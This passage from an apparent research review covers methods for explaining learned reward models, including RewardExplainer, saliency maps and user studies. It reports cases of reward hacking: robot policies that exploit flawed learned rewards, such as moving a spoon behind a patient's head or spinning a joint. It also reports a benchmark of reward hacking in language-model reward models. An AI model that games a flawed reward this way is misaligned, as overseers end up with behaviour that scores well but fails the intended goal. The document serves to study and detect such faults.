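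*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to reward models for language models. It trains an explainer to describe behaviours that might explain why one reply scored higher than another, such as dividing a process into ordered steps. A separate language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The explainer is then trained to prefer explanations that passed over ones that failed.

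The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed in both directions on replies the explainer had not seen in training. RewardExplainer's figures are for a version built on the small language model Qwen3-4B.

| Reward model | Method with a fixed list of attributes | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21 | 36 | 48 |
| Skywork | 23 | 35 | 41 |
| RM-Mistral | 19 | 38 | 43 |

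RewardExplainer did best on all three, but more than half of its explanations still failed. It had an advantage over GPT-4o because it had trained on the results of the same kind of test. If edits moved the scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass in both directions, so a control with irrelevant edits would make these figures easier to interpret.

He and colleagues used the explanations to identify six superficial habits that RM-Mistral appeared to reward, such as padding a reply or sounding more certain. They added these habits to worse replies and trained the reward models to still prefer the better ones. RM-Mistral's score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the habits added about 2.5 points. For Skywork, targeting added less than half a point.

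### A reward model that predicts well and fails

Tien and colleagues' main experiments provide a good test case for any explanation. They trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 scripted comparisons each:

| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
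| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The bad policies earned higher returns than the good ones under the learned rewards, so poor training of the agents does not explain these failures. In the reaching task, the failed policy had a return of 45.0 under the learned reward, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward.

In the feeding task, almost all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. The model learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. Because this difference is negative when the spoon is behind the mouth, the model gave an even higher reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head.

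An explanation that only ranks features by importance would not reveal this fault. It would correctly rank the spoon's position relative to the mouth first, which sounds reassuring. Showing the most important recorded frames would probably not help either, since few recordings include a spoon behind the head. To expose the fault, someone could move the spoon to the same distance on the other side of the mouth and check whether the predicted reward changes.

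An explanation should therefore be *faithful* to the model, meaning that changing what the explanation identifies as important changes the reward as the explanation predicts. Researchers should test this on a trained agent's behaviour as well as on the original recordings. Tien and colleagues found that reward models trained on noisy preferences looked closer to the true reward than those trained on noise-free preferences when measured on the training data, but further from it on the agents' own behaviour. Prediction accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. In one case, a model with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than a model with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

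The explanation should also be *stable*, meaning that reward models trained on the same answers from different random starting weights should have broadly similar explanations. Two random selections of a tenth of the states would overlap by about 10%, so an overlap of 15% between the top tenth of states for two models would mean that the starting weights largely determined the explanation. But high agreement wouldn't show that the models are right. In CartPole, the tree and the neural network both failed when the cart started at the edge of its range.

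### Attention and saliency

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights count as explanations. Some argue that they do because the weights are part of the model's calculation and so describe something the model really does. Others point to experiments with language tasks, where very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. These different weights may all be valid explanations, but that doesn't help a person who needs to know which feature to correct.

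With learned rewards, it also matters whether the weights are meant to explain the predicted preference or the agent's behavior. Preference Transformer's agent never uses the weights, so a moment with a large weight may help explain the predicted preference but have little effect on what the agent learns to do.

A *saliency map* can mislead in a different way, by ignoring how much each input can vary. It usually shows the gradient of the reward with respect to each input, which is how much a small change in that input would change the reward. Suppose the gradient is −1 for the distance to a target and 0.1 for the speed of a joint. Distance looks ten times as important. But if distance can vary by only 0.5 and speed by 40, the agent can gain at most 0.5 by getting closer and 4 by spinning the joint faster.

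This is close to what happened in Tien and colleagues' reaching task, where the robot folded its arm and spun. Saliency maps helped them diagnose the failure, but only alongside a plot of how much each feature varied as the agent acted. The map alone showed only a slight reward for speed. Jenner and Gleave cite earlier work that found saliency maps helpful for understanding reward models but significantly limited. Kalra and Brown avoided heatmaps on Atari because earlier results were mixed. Attention weights and saliency maps are probably best used to suggest which inputs to edit.

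### Do explanations help people?

Even a faithful and stable explanation is of little use if people can't act on it. In the most relevant experiment on labelling, a user study by Merker and colleagues, a robot asked for comparisons about whatever a teacher had neglected. Twelve people each answered ten comparisons per task about how a robot arm should carry a mug. In half the conditions, the robot first named the feature it was uncertain about, such as the distance to a laptop.

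Naming the feature significantly improved the learned reward (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001), and it helped more when the program also took that uncertainty into account in choosing its questions. Participants found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, but did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn.

This explanation described what the robot did not know rather than what its reward model had learned. It was always correct because the researchers used the true list of neglected features. In their simulations, where simulated people ignored everything except the named features, explanations sometimes made the final reward worse because the answers contained no information about how to balance those features against the rest. One human participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. An explanation can therefore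 change what people attend to when they answer, which makes it harder to tell what they cared about beforehand.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, compared an explanation with watching the robot. Twelve people corrected a real robot arm by giving new demonstrations. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It got worse by 0.016 when people first watched the robot act on its current reward, and by 0.018 when they had no guidance. The improvement is small, and part of it may come from the learning program, which gave the named feature more weight in the new demonstrations. Still, watching the robot gave about the same result as no guidance, which suggests that people struggle to work out a fault in the reward from behaviour alone.

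People also have difficulty judging a reward function directly. In the user study in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), participants had to choose reward functions that would improve a policy. When they saw only the reward functions, 55% of participants did no better than random choice. Most did better when they also saw a score for how well each reward function was aligned with preferences. One participant valued seeing which trajectories were aligned and which were not.

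Asking people which explanation they like is a poor substitute for measuring whether it helps. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) collected 18,891 comparisons of explanations from 1,819 people, who tended to prefer longer ones. A language model trained on these preferences often pointed to signs of human authorship in AI-written texts.

Explanations of a reward model are also limited in what they can reveal about the people who labelled the data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often form an opinion only when asked, or answer without having one. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from language-model data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An explanation could describe exactly how a model reproduces such answers without identifying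 anything that people cared about.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing people an explanation of a reward model learned from comparisons improves their later comparisons or lets them spot a bad reward. In the tree studies, the researchers, who knew the tasks well, diagnosed the faults themselves. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) proposed measures of how well people understand a reward and planned an experiment to compare kinds of explanation, but only for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

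Tien and colleagues have released their code and training data, so other researchers could run the missing experiment with reward models that have known faults. They could mix these with sound models and divide participants into three groups. The first would see only the agents' behaviour, the second would see the behaviour with an explanation, and the third would see the behaviour with an explanation taken from a different model. The third group is needed because any explanation might make people look more carefully. The researchers should also count how often people reject a sound model, since an explanation that made people suspicious of every reward would lead them to reject all the faulty ones without helping them tell faulty from sound.
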